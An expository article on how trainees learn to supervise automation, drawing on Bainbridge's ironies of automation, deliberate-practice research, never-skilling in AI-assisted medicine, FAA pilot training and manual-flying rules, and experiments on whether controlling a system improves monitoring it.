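# How novices become competent supervisors when automation does the junior work

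## How junior work produced expertise, and what changes when it is automated

In most skilled occupations, beginners learn partly by doing simpler work under someone experienced. Automation now does much of that work, but employers still want supervisors who can give an automated system its task, check what it does and step in when it is wrong. These supervisors used to learn by doing the junior work themselves. Airlines faced the problem of training them without it decades ago, and hospitals, software companies, law firms and consultancies have faced it more recently.

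Junior doctors often write the discharge summary, the document a hospital sends out with a departing patient so that the next doctor knows what happened. To write it, they have to go back through the stay, decide which findings mattered and put the reasons for the treatment in order. This gives them practice in clinical reasoning that nobody has to schedule or pay for separately. A language model can now write the summary. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) who hands the summary to such a system and submits the result after looking it over without scrutiny. The summary may be good, but the resident has not done the reasoning. The paper also cites a report of a second-year resident whose AI-written note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the thinking behind it when asked.

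### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before language models existed. She was writing mainly about process plants, where operators had once controlled the process by hand and now mostly watched a control system do it. Designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to replace them with automation. The operators keep only the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

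Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, decay without use, so an expert who has only been watching an automated process may perform like a novice when taking over. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the right actions may be unusual ones. The operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a recent clumsy correction. Bainbridge concluded that an operator taking over needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

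Knowledge, like dexterity, fades without use. People retrieve best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge expected operators to understand and remember little of a classroom course that had no practical exercises. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

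Most of this concerns people who once had the skill. In one sentence of the 1983 paper, Bainbridge also reported some concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and had no original data on trainees who had never controlled a plant by hand.

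One proposed remedy was for operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was impossible, they would need a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice operators get on the job and the more training they may need.

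### Three theories of how people acquire skill

Apprentices learn by doing real work of rising difficulty beside someone more skilled, often in exchange for cheap labour. The best-known account of apprenticeship is *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger. In their account, newcomers start with tasks that are necessary to the product but in which mistakes do little damage, and take on more central work as they become competent. Among the Liberian tailors Lave studied, apprentices began with the last steps in making a garment, such as hems and buttons, then learned to sew, and only later learned to cut the cloth. Finishing taught them how a garment goes together, and sewing taught them why the pieces are shaped as they are. They therefore understood the pieces before they started cutting, when a mistake could ruin a length of cloth.

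Novices doing peripheral tasks have to be able to see the skilled work, though. Lave and Wenger also discuss supermarket butchers whose apprentices wrapped meat where they could not watch the skilled cutters, and so had little chance to learn cutting. Even without automation, junior work can provide cheap labour without training the people who do it.

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice*, gave ordinary work much less credit for producing expertise. Deliberate practice consists of exercises that target a particular weakness, with immediate feedback and repetition, ideally under a mentor who can diagnose the learner's errors and judge when to move on to something harder. Work rarely allows this, because mistakes have serious consequences and the need to perform well right away leads people to rely on familiar methods. A baseball batter may face several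 hundred pitches in a three-hour practice session, but only 5 to 15 in a game of the same length, of which perhaps one or two bear on a given weakness. But deliberate practice earns no money and takes up a mentor's time, while an apprentice's work produces something people will pay for.

The evidence in 1993 came largely from musicians. By the age of 20 the best violinists at a music academy had put in more than 10,000 hours of practice on average, against about 4,600 for the least accomplished group. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, asked how well hours of practice predict performance across many fields, and pooled 157 correlations from 88 studies. Their measure is the share of variance explained, the square of the correlation. The average correlation was 0.35, which gives 0.35², or about 12%, and leaves 88% of the differences between people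 to other causes, including errors of measurement. The three authors revised their figures slightly in a *Corrigendum* (2018), and repeat the new ones in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | After correction | Correlations (2014) | Participants (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 | 1,259 |
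| Sports | 18% | 20% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 7 | 321 |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 157 | 11,135 |

Practice also explained less for less predictable tasks. It explained 24% for activities like running and 4% for activities like handling an aviation emergency, which is closer to what a supervisor of automation has to do.

K. Anders Ericsson replied that the meta-analysis had measured something other than deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five conditions: a clear goal, a task the learner can perform alone, immediate feedback, the chance to repeat, and individual guidance from a mentor. Macnamara and colleagues had counted lectures, team training and watching sport on television. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed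 Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reviewed the 157 correlations and kept only the 14 for solitary or individually guided practice aimed at the performance in question. These averaged 0.54, or 29% of the variance. After adjusting for unreliable measurement, with assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for people's recollections of their practice and 0.8 for performance, they put the variance explained at 0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8), or about 61%.

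That last figure depends heavily on the 0.6. Hambrick and colleagues had earlier assumed 0.8 for practice in chess and music, and with that value the same calculation gives about 46%. They also accuse Ericsson of shifting the definition over the years and of rejecting studies, including some of his own, that he had once cited to support the theory. In Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, practice with a mentor's guidance (0.56) did not differ reliably from practice without it (0.51), which weakens the case for the fifth condition.

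This dispute is of limited use for understanding junior work. None of the 14 surviving correlations came from a profession, so one side has seven data points on professions and the other has none. Both sides are also trying to explain why some people perform better than others. Hambrick and colleagues stress that everyone in a group can improve with training even when hours of training do not predict who performs best. The 1% in the table is therefore not evidence that a profession can take practice away from its juniors without harm.

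Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a task they cannot yet do alone, and the helper withdraws it as the learner's skill grows. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of a tutor helping young children build a wooden pyramid. The tutor controls the parts the child cannot yet manage, so the child can concentrate on the parts within reach and still take part in the whole task. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, calls the 1976 paper descriptive, and a description of tutoring cannot establish that this way of helping teaches more than another.

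Unlike a tutor, who does the hard parts of a task and leaves the learner the easy ones, the automation that Bainbridge described does the easy parts, leaves the hard ones, and stays in place however much the person improves. AI systems that can also do the hard parts could in principle serve as scaffolding, provided someone sets them to do less as the learner gets better.

### Assisted performance and unaided skill

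Assisted performance is how well someone does while the tool is available. Unaided skill is how well they do without it, and it is the usual test of what they have learned. Fan (2026) expresses this distinction in symbols in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Y is the immediate output, such as an essay or a program. K₀ is what the person can do without the tool at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use, including after a delay and on new problems. Learning is the change in unaided skill, ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

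Output (Y) can rise whether the person's skill grows or declines (ΔK), because Y comes from the person and the tool together. A better tool can raise Y even while the person contributes less. ΔK seems to depend on which parts of the work the person did. Recalling what one has learned, monitoring one's work and correcting one's own errors slow a task down, but they often make the learning last, and a capable assistant can take over all of them.

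The trials that Fan collects have mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Yizhou Fan and colleagues found better essays but no detectable difference in knowledge gained, while Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. A trial with professional programmers found a loss, as Liu and colleagues did. People who asked for explanations or hints tended to do better afterwards than people who asked for finished answers. But they chose how to use the tool, so the stronger learners may simply have chosen differently.

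Large records of everyday AI use cannot show how well people work without the tool, because they log tasks and outputs but contain no tests with the tool switched off. An employer who counts finished discharge summaries is also measuring only output.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical writers have recently named three ways automation can harm unaided skill. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, as with Bainbridge's plant operators. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work that would have formed it. Mis-skilling is learning a faulty version of a skill by absorbing the automation's errors.

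Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, can obviously lead to mis-skilling. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation, and the students' confidence no longer predicted whether they were right. This shows how a tool can introduce errors, but finding out whether they persist would require a later test without the tool.

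Never-skilling is the hardest of these to detect. If a doctor diagnoses worse this year than last, the decline shows up against the doctor's earlier performance. A trainee starts with little skill and may well improve while using the automation, so the trainee appears to be learning. Testing that trainee cannot reveal how much skill the same person would have gained without it. That requires a comparable group who learned the older way, which is hard to find once a whole profession trains with the tool. The gap is also hard to see in daily work, because the tool makes up for the missing skill.

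Greengrass points out that even a test taken without AI may not show whether a doctor who fails to recognise a disease has forgotten it or never learned it. A doctor who once knew the disease should relearn it faster, but for doctors who use AI this is so far a prediction from memory research. Greengrass also suspects that never-skilling extends well beyond juniors, because experienced doctors meet unfamiliar conditions throughout their careers and may rely on AI most in those cases.

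### What to ask when a machine takes over junior work

How much a profession loses when junior work is automated depends partly on which part of the work taught the skill. To write a discharge summary, a resident types, formats, looks up dates and works out what was wrong with the patient. Probably only the last of these teaches much about diagnosis, so a hospital could automate the typing with little harm to anyone's training.

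Another question is whether a supervisor of automation still needs the skill. Bainbridge thought this depended on the process: where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that expertise is becoming the ability to guide, assess and take responsibility for work that the expert may not be able to do. They support this with philosophical argument and the story of one accountant, but do not measure how well such people catch errors. They also concede that AI may be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people developed the necessary judgement.

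Possible replacements for the lost practice include Bainbridge's periods of manual control and simulators, unaided exercises with a mentor, and Greengrass's proposed AI system that prompts doctors for their own diagnosis before showing its answer. All of these take extra time or money, whereas juniors used to practise on work that somebody had to do anyway, such as writing discharge summaries.

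## How airlines turn a new pilot into a supervisor of automation

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they supervise automation, and most of their training takes place outside an airline's ordinary work. Trainees often pay for their own lessons in small aircraft, and an airline later pays for time in a simulator. They train on passenger flights only near the end, with a training captain in the other seat. The stages are similar in most countries, but the hours and licences differ. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets them.

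### Crew roles and cockpit equipment

Most airliners have two pilots. The captain commands the aircraft and has final responsibility for the flight, and the first officer is second in command. The pilots also divide the work regardless of rank. At any moment, one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the path and the systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. Crews usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, so a new first officer may be flying while a captain with twenty years' experience monitors.

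Four systems do much of the flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle sets engine power, often to hold a chosen speed. The flight director calculates how far to raise or lower the nose and how steeply to bank, and shows the answer as a moving cue on the pilot's main display. The pilot or the autopilot still has to move the controls to follow the cue. The flight management computer stores the route and works out where to turn and when to start descending, using the weights, winds and altitudes the crew enters.

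These systems have many modes. In one, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose while engine power stays fixed. In another, the autopilot holds the path and the autothrottle controls the speed. A small display shows which modes are active, and a pilot who misreads it may expect the aircraft to do something it won't.

Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, the pilot flying is in control of the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. The pilot monitoring follows a set procedure for stepping in. If the aircraft drifts above its path on the final descent, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high" (a dot is a mark on the instrument). If the pilot flying ignores two such calls, the pilot monitoring takes control and abandons the landing. Both pilots therefore supervise the automation, and the pilot monitoring also checks the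 pilot flying.

### From a light aircraft to passenger flights

Ab initio training takes a person with no flying experience to a professional pilot's licence. The trainee starts by flying a light aircraft by hand, usually one with a single propeller. An instructor sits alongside with a second set of controls, comments as things happen and takes over when necessary. The trainee learns how nose position and engine power together determine speed and climb, and learns to land. Once the instructor judges it safe, the trainee flies alone. To get a first licence, the trainee must pass a written exam, then an oral and flying test with an examiner.

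Unlike Lave's apprentice tailors, a trainee pilot does the whole job, from take-off to landing, almost from the start, but in a simpler and slower aircraft.

The trainee next learns instrument flying, wearing a hood that hides the view outside and using the instruments alone. The trainee must constantly scan several dials to hold height and heading, while also working out the aircraft's position, allowing for wind and talking to air traffic control. The instructor can have the trainee fly the same approach several times in an afternoon and point out what went wrong each time, which comes close to what Ericsson meant by deliberate practice. This stage ends with another flight test.

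A US airline cannot employ a new pilot as a first officer straight away. The Code of Federal Regulations requires first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US licence, and a type rating, which is a qualification for one model of aircraft. The certificate normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, with reductions for some military pilots and aviation graduates. Many American pilots build up these hours as instructors. That gives them practice at watching someone else fly and deciding when to take over, which they will need in an airliner.

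Airline training starts in a classroom. Under federal rules (eCFR, *Training Program*), pilots new to jets need 110 or 120 hours of instruction, depending on their earlier training, unless the FAA approves less. They then move to a full flight simulator, which replicates the cockpit and handling of one type of airliner. There they learn the automation and the airline's procedures, and an instructor can simulate equipment failures that would be dangerous in the air.

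The law requires pilots to do some of their simulator training by hand. They must fly near the aircraft's minimum speed, fly without reliable airspeed readings, and fly a departure and an arrival on instruments. They also practise recovering from extreme attitudes, from a bounced landing and from a full stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots must repeat the bounced-landing training every 36 months and the rest every 24 months.

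The simulator course ends with a proficiency check. A trainee who does well and has an instructor's recommendation can take the check before completing the standard number of flying hours. The FAA watches the failure rate on these early checks for signs that airlines are rushing trainees. If trainees fail a fifth of the early checks at one training base within six months, the airline loses the option there until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

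New pilots must also watch at least two complete flights from the observer seat, a spare seat in the cockpit. The airline can schedule these before or after the simulator course, as long as they come before the trainee first flies passengers.

On those flights the trainee works as first officer beside a check pilot, a captain the airline has approved to train and assess others. On a jet, this stage lasts at least 25 hours and four flights, and the trainee must be the pilot flying on at least two of them. Until 1995 a new first officer could complete it by watching someone else do the job, but the FAA ended that option in a rule reproduced on govinfo.

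The trainee can then fly with ordinary captains. But until a first officer has 100 hours on the type, the captain must make the take-offs and landings at certain difficult airports and whenever visibility is poor, the runway is slippery or the crosswind is above 15 knots. The Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception when the captain is a check pilot. At least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours on the type, so an airline can't pair two beginners.

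These limits resemble scaffolding, except that they end after a fixed number of hours, regardless of how well the first officer is landing. New pilots must also fly 100 hours within 120 days of their check, so that they use their new skills before they forget them. The airline can extend this period to up to 150 days, but only if the pilot completes refresher training or a check pilot finds on a flight that they have kept up their skills.

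A first officer usually needs 1,000 hours in airline service, or in certain similar operations, before becoming a captain. The candidate then takes another course and flies as captain with a check pilot on board. An FAA inspector watches at least one of these flights.

All of these requirements are binding, but the ones trainees meet on passenger flights are counts of hours, flights and landings. None of those sets a minimum time with the autopilot off, so a trainee could complete the 25 hours beside a check pilot with the autopilot on for nearly all of them.

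### The 2020 rule on observation and mentoring

The observation flights come from the FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020), a rule that also covers how captains treat junior colleagues. It arose more from concerns about discipline and leadership than about automation. In 2004 two Pinnacle Airlines pilots stalled a jet carrying no passengers, lost both engines and died in the crash. Investigators blamed unprofessional behaviour and poor flying, among other causes. In 2009 two Colgan Air pilots failed to monitor their airspeed near Buffalo, the captain reacted wrongly to the stall warning, and the crash killed 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering the FAA to write rules on mentoring, professional development and leadership.

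Airlines had to start the observation flights by April 2022. The new pilot wears a headset and can hear the crew and the controllers. Lave and Wenger's apprentice butchers couldn't observe skilled work in this way. But two flights are very few, and the trainee doesn't have to pass a test on what they observed. The flights probably help trainees get used to the workplace, which would fit the FAA's name for them, "operations familiarization".

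Captains must now take mentoring training every 36 months, with instruction and discussion on how to pass on good flying and professional standards to new pilots. The FAA gave airlines until April 2023 to train the captains they already had. First officers who act as relief captains on long flights must take leadership training but not mentoring training.

The FAA's draft rule, *Pilot Professional Development* (2016), would have required each airline to set up a committee, with at least one manager and one pilot, to develop and oversee a formal mentoring programme. The committee would have had to meet at least once a year. The FAA dropped the committee requirement from the final rule. American captains therefore have to learn how to mentor, but the rule doesn't require their airlines to run a mentoring programme.

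There is little evidence that such courses work. After the crash, Pinnacle extended its leadership training for future captains from two hours to eight, and the share of candidates passing at the first attempt rose from 78% in July 2004 to 92% in October 2006. But there was no comparison group, and a captain who passes a course may still be a poor mentor.

The FAA estimated that the whole rule would cost airlines $90.0 million over ten years and save them $95.5 million. The rule also shortened some of pilots' recurring classroom training, so airlines did not have to add the new courses to everything they already taught.

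### The FAA's 2022 advice on manual flight

*Flightpath Management* deals much more directly with automation. It is an advisory circular, so it has no legal force, and airlines may meet the underlying rules in other ways. To write it, the FAA drew on studies of accidents and incidents and on several years of recommendations from industry committees.

The central claim of the FAA's guidance to airlines is that manual flight is the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills. The FAA counts a pilot as flying manually whenever they physically control the aircraft's pitch, roll, yaw or thrust, even if some automation is on. On average, pilots do this for only a small part of a flight, usually at take-off and landing. The FAA advises airlines to teach manual flying from the beginning of training and to keep pilots practising throughout their careers.

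The circular divides the skill into three parts. Cognitive skills include judging the situation, calculating and picturing the path ahead. Psychomotor skills are physical actions, such as moving the control stick and the thrust levers. Communication skills include briefing the other pilot and dealing with air traffic control. A pilot who descends by hand while turning onto the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline needs all three at once. The pilot must combine speed, height, bank and how fast the beam is approaching, make the right movements, and keep the other pilot and the controller informed.

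This division matters because people often think of hand flying as a matter of dexterity. In accident and incident reports, the FAA found a pattern of manual flying errors during abnormal events, and it traced the errors to weak cognitive skills. These reports cannot show how often pilots with the same weaknesses coped without incident. Experiments on pilots' skills test the link between cognitive skills and flying errors more directly.

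The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different systems switched off. It lists five combinations as examples:

| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off | Sets engine power |
| On | Off | On | Moves the flight controls, following the cue |
| On | Off | Off | Moves the flight controls, following the cue, and sets engine power |
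| Off | Off | On | Moves the flight controls without a cue |
| Off | Off | Off | Moves the flight controls without a cue and sets engine power |

Airlines sometimes rank such combinations of systems as "levels" of automation. The FAA discourages defining levels other than all systems on and all systems off, because pilots can switch each system independently and the combinations don't fall into a simple order.

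Pilots know many of the hand-flown test exercises in advance, such as an approach with one engine out, and have flown them many times. They can become good at these exercises without becoming good at flying by hand in general, so the FAA suggests adding situations that pilots don't expect. One is a hand-flown visual approach that starts 20 miles from the airport, without the flight director, the autothrottle or help from air traffic control.

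The FAA also advises instructors to let a simulated emergency run to its end. For example, the trim system, which balances the forces on the controls, can fail by running on its own. In many simulator sessions, an instructor could stop the exercise once the pilots have completed the immediate actions from memory. The FAA wants the pilots to go on to diagnose the fault, work through the checklists and land the damaged aircraft by hand.

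The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals on passenger flights, at least periodically. It leaves the decision to the captain, who should consider weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises against blanket rules such as never flying manually at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless an airline has validated scientific evidence for the number.

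A quota could push a tired crew into hand flying on a bad night to make up the hours, but the FAA doesn't offer any other measure of how much practice is enough. Every factor on the captain's list is a sensible reason to leave the autopilot on, and a pilot who mostly flies at night into busy airports may find one on almost every flight. Long-haul crews also carry extra pilots who share very few landings, and the FAA asks airlines to make sure that these pilots get regular time at the controls too.

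Manual practice is therefore compulsory in the simulator but only recommended on passenger flights. In 2013 the FAA made much of the simulator training compulsory, with an emphasis on manual handling, stall recovery and training for the pilot monitoring. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, pointed out that current rules do not require manual practice more often than the annual checks. The FAA still listed the 2022 circular as active in January 2026, and the Code of Federal Regulations still required the observation flights in February. The July 2026 eCFR text shows no amendments after 2024 to the sections on manual manoeuvres and mentoring training.

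### A descent with progressively fewer aids

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet towards a runway at sea level. The usual final path slopes down at 3 degrees. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, so on that slope the aircraft loses 6,076 × tan 3°, or about 318 feet, per mile. It therefore needs a little over three miles to descend 1,000 feet. Pilots commonly round this to three, and add about a mile for every 10 knots of speed they need to lose.

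With all the automation on, the flight management computer calculates where to start the descent, and the autopilot and autothrottle fly it. The pilot still needs a rough estimate to check the computer against. At three miles per thousand feet, descending from 35,000 feet takes 105 miles, and slowing from 290 to 140 knots takes another 15, so the descent should begin about 120 miles out. If the computer proposes 70, someone has probably entered a wrong number. The FAA recommends teaching rules of thumb for such checks, and cites an airline industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using the computer.

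An aircraft is at 10,000 feet and 250 knots when a controller takes it off its programmed route and gives it a short cut, leaving 32 miles to the runway. The flight management computer no longer guides the descent, so the pilot has to choose the heading and rate of descent that the autopilot follows. The aircraft needs 30 miles to descend and another 11 to slow to 140 knots, for a total of 41. It is 9 miles short, or about 3,000 feet too high. The pilot can raise the speedbrakes (panels on the wings that add drag), lower the wheels early or ask the controller for a longer route. The aircraft can become impossible to land from this approach even while the autopilot holds the selected heading perfectly.

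With the autopilot off, the pilot moves the controls to follow the flight director's cue, while the autothrottle holds the speed. This takes a steady hand, but the flight director still calculates the pitch and bank. The pilot mainly has to check that the flight director is in the right mode and that its cue makes sense.

With the autothrottle off, the pilot also has to set the power. Lowering the wheels adds drag, so the aircraft needs more thrust to keep its speed. On an airliner with engines under the wings, more thrust tends to push the nose up, and the pilot has to correct for that too. Jet engines take a few seconds to respond, so the pilot has to add power before the speed gets too low.

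With the flight director off, the instruments show how far the aircraft is from the correct path but not how to correct it, so the pilot has to find the right descent rate and heading. For a 3-degree path, the descent rate in feet per minute is roughly five times the ground speed in knots. At an airspeed of 140 knots, that is 700 feet per minute in still air and 600 with a 20-knot headwind. A 15-knot crosswind pushes the aircraft off its heading by about 60 × 15 / 140, or 6 degrees, so the pilot points the nose 6 degrees into the wind. The pilot starts with these values, then watches which way the needles move and adjusts.

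In the FAA's 20-mile visual approach, the pilot also has no guidance from the ground and decides when to descend, turn and slow down. An aircraft at 6,000 feet and 210 knots, with 20 miles to fly, has enough distance to descend, which takes 18 miles, but not to slow to 140 knots as well, which takes another 7. Slowing down leaves 13 miles for the descent, enough to lose only about 4,300 feet, so the aircraft is roughly 1,700 feet too high for its speed. Pilots call this kind of planning "energy management" because height and speed are both energy that the aircraft has to lose before it lands.

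Pilots do most of the arithmetic for a visual approach early, while the aircraft is still miles from the runway. So the FAA warns airlines against judging a pilot's visual approaches from the last few miles alone, with the wheels and flaps already down, because that mainly tests manual flying skill.

### How much pilots fly by hand

The largest set of answers comes from *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. It covered 5,650 pilots, 56% of them captains. The pilots reported their own habits, many skipped questions, and only about 4% of those who gave a region worked in North America. The survey came out two years before the FAA's circular, so it can't show whether American airlines have followed the circular's advice.

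IATA asked pilots what share of their approaches they flew with various aids off. Of those who answered about flying with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, 53% said they never did. For the autopilot and autothrottle together, 44% said never. Answers for the autopilot alone varied widely, with 19% saying none of their approaches and 16% saying all of them. Some pilots may have counted any approach on which they switched off the autopilot shortly before touchdown, while others may have counted only longer stretches without it.

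Most of the pilots said they usually disconnect the autopilot at a particular height, generally about 1,000 feet. At a descent rate of 700 feet per minute, they then have less than a minute and a half before landing. Nearly half of the pilots flew fewer than five flights in a typical working week. A pilot who makes four flights a week, acts as the pilot flying on two of them and disconnects at 1,000 feet flies approaches by hand for about three minutes a week. At 1,000 feet the aircraft should already be lined up at the right speed, so the pilot gets almost no practice at the calculations that got it there.

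Airline policy seems to explain part of this. Only 36% of pilots said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. The share was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. On a separate question, about 31% said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible. A larger group, 58%, said their airline encouraged manual flying when conditions were suitable.

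Written encouragement doesn't always get pilots to fly by hand. Airlines record flight data that shows when a pilot goes outside set limits, which is more likely when flying by hand. Several pilots wrote that managers used these records to punish people. One described an airline where the manual seemed to encourage hand flying but pilots were afraid to do it. IATA recommends that airlines use the data to find weaknesses in training, not to punish pilots.

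In an IATA survey, 37% of pilots said they had at some time been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot, for reasons such as fatigue, bad weather, company policy and a lack of confidence in their own flying. Asked what they would do if they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on, 79% said they would keep the automation engaged, nearly all to reduce their workload. That is often sensible, since it frees the pilot to think. It works less well when the automation is causing the confusion, and a pilot who has hardly flown by hand for months then has to take over.

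## Experiments on whether doing a task makes people better at monitoring it

Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand so that they can take over from the autopilot, but a pilot has to notice a problem before taking over. The FAA regards manual flight as the foundation of a pilot's other technical skills, which implies that hand flying should also help pilots notice sooner when the autopilot is flying badly. If making diagnoses likewise helps doctors spot an AI system's mistakes, then taking away junior work weakens supervision even where nobody has to take over. Researchers have tested whether doing a task makes people better at monitoring it since the 1960s, with mixed results.

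### Steering a cursor and watching an autopilot steer it

Kessel and Wickens, two psychologists at the University of Illinois, ran the most direct test. *The Internal Model*, their conference report from the late 1970s, describes the experiment in detail. The journal version is *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982).

Eighteen male students sat at a small screen on which a target moved along a partly predictable path. The task was to keep a cursor on the target while random disturbances pushed it off course. Some students steered the cursor with a joystick, while others watched a simulated autopilot steer it.

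Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to the stick. Normally the stick's position set a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration, with a weight of 0.3 on acceleration, and the change raised that weight to 0.9. When the stick sets speed, the cursor stops as soon as the stick returns to the centre, but when it sets acceleration, the cursor keeps moving until someone pushes the stick the other way, so the person steering has to think further ahead.

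The students had to press a trigger when they noticed a change. The computer made changes only while the cursor was close to the target, so that no visible jump would reveal them. If a student didn't respond within six seconds, the change counted as missed and the system went back to normal. Each run lasted 150 seconds and contained about five changes.

Kessel and Wickens divided the students into three groups and had two of the groups switch roles halfway through the six days:

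| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered | Watched |
| 2 | Watched | Steered |
| 3 | Watched | Watched |

The first day of each half was for training, and the experimenters took measurements on the other two days. On each of those days the students did five runs with no other task and ten in which they also had to keep an unstable marker centred with the left hand. The experimenters used Group 3 to check whether students got better at watching just because they had spent longer in the laboratory. If so, this group would also improve in the second half.

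A student can detect changes quickly by pressing the trigger at the slightest suspicion, at the price of many false alarms. The experimenters therefore combined speed and accuracy in one score:

score = 10 × A − t

Here t is the average response time in seconds. A measures how well the student told real changes from normal running, counting both hits and false alarms, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. A student who guessed and took five seconds would score 10 × 0.5 − 5 = 0, and one who detected every change perfectly and instantly would score 10. An accuracy of 0.95 with a response time of 2.5 seconds would score 7. In the formula, a difference of 0.1 in accuracy counts as much as one second. Kessel and Wickens based this rate on the spread of their own data and called the units somewhat arbitrary.

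### What carried over when the students switched roles

In the first half, the students who steered detected changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. A difference that large in the combined score would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

After the switch, the students who had steered first monitored better than students watching for the first time. Group 3 did no better in its second three days of watching than in its first three, so familiarity with the laboratory probably doesn't explain the advantage. The statistical test for the advantage used only the runs without the second task.

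The former controllers still detected changes less well than the students who were steering. Steering seems to have given people both better information at the time and knowledge they could use later. Only the lasting knowledge is a reason to have future supervisors practice manual control, since they will not be at the controls when supervising automation.

Practice at watching helped much less with steering. On the first day of measurement, Group 2 steered much better than Group 1 had on its first attempt. This advantage was gone by the second day, and the difference over both days was not statistically significant.

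These results fit Bainbridge's view that people come to understand a process by acting on it. But each comparison involved about a dozen students, too few to rule out a modest lasting benefit from watching. The second half immediately followed the first, so the experiment can't show whether the controllers' advantage would have survived six months of watching. The students also knew that changes were coming, faced one about every half-minute, and had practised with the altered response on the training day. An airline pilot may fly for years before a particular failure occurs, and may never have felt it before.

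### How steering might improve monitoring

Wickens and Kessel (1977) had already proposed, in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, that a person needs an idea of how the system normally behaves, which they call an internal model, and information about what it is doing now to detect a fault. For any input, the model gives a range of responses the person would regard as normal. The narrower that range, the smaller the fault the person can detect.

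People who steer can compare how they moved the stick with how the cursor moved, and can test a suspicion by moving the stick and seeing what happens. People who watch find it harder to tell whether the autopilot or a disturbance moved the cursor, so their idea of how it normally moves stays vaguer.

The person steering may also feel a fault through the hand, because when the cursor starts responding differently, they begin to move the stick differently to compensate. But good compensation removes the error from the screen, so a skilled controller could leave little of the fault to see.

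People who are only watching make no corrections to feel, so the advantage that carried over must have come from something else, most plausibly a better internal model of the system. In the 1982 paper, Kessel and Wickens also report that monitors who had steered relied on different perceptual cues from monitors who had not.

The feel of the stick may matter less than the researchers first thought, even during steering. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a separate experiment in which they compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that didn't. They expected detection to be worse without the resistance, but it wasn't. The students could still feel where their hands were, however, so this doesn't rule out hand cues altogether.

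### Pilots who noticed failures sooner under automatic control

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, got the opposite result with fifteen professional pilots, who made simulated landings in very poor visibility. In some runs the pilot controlled the whole flight path, and in others the autopilot did. In the rest, one controlled side-to-side movement and the other controlled the descent. The pilots noticed failures significantly faster in a part of the path that the autopilot was controlling than in one they were controlling. According to Gawron, the only failures they missed were in parts they were flying themselves.

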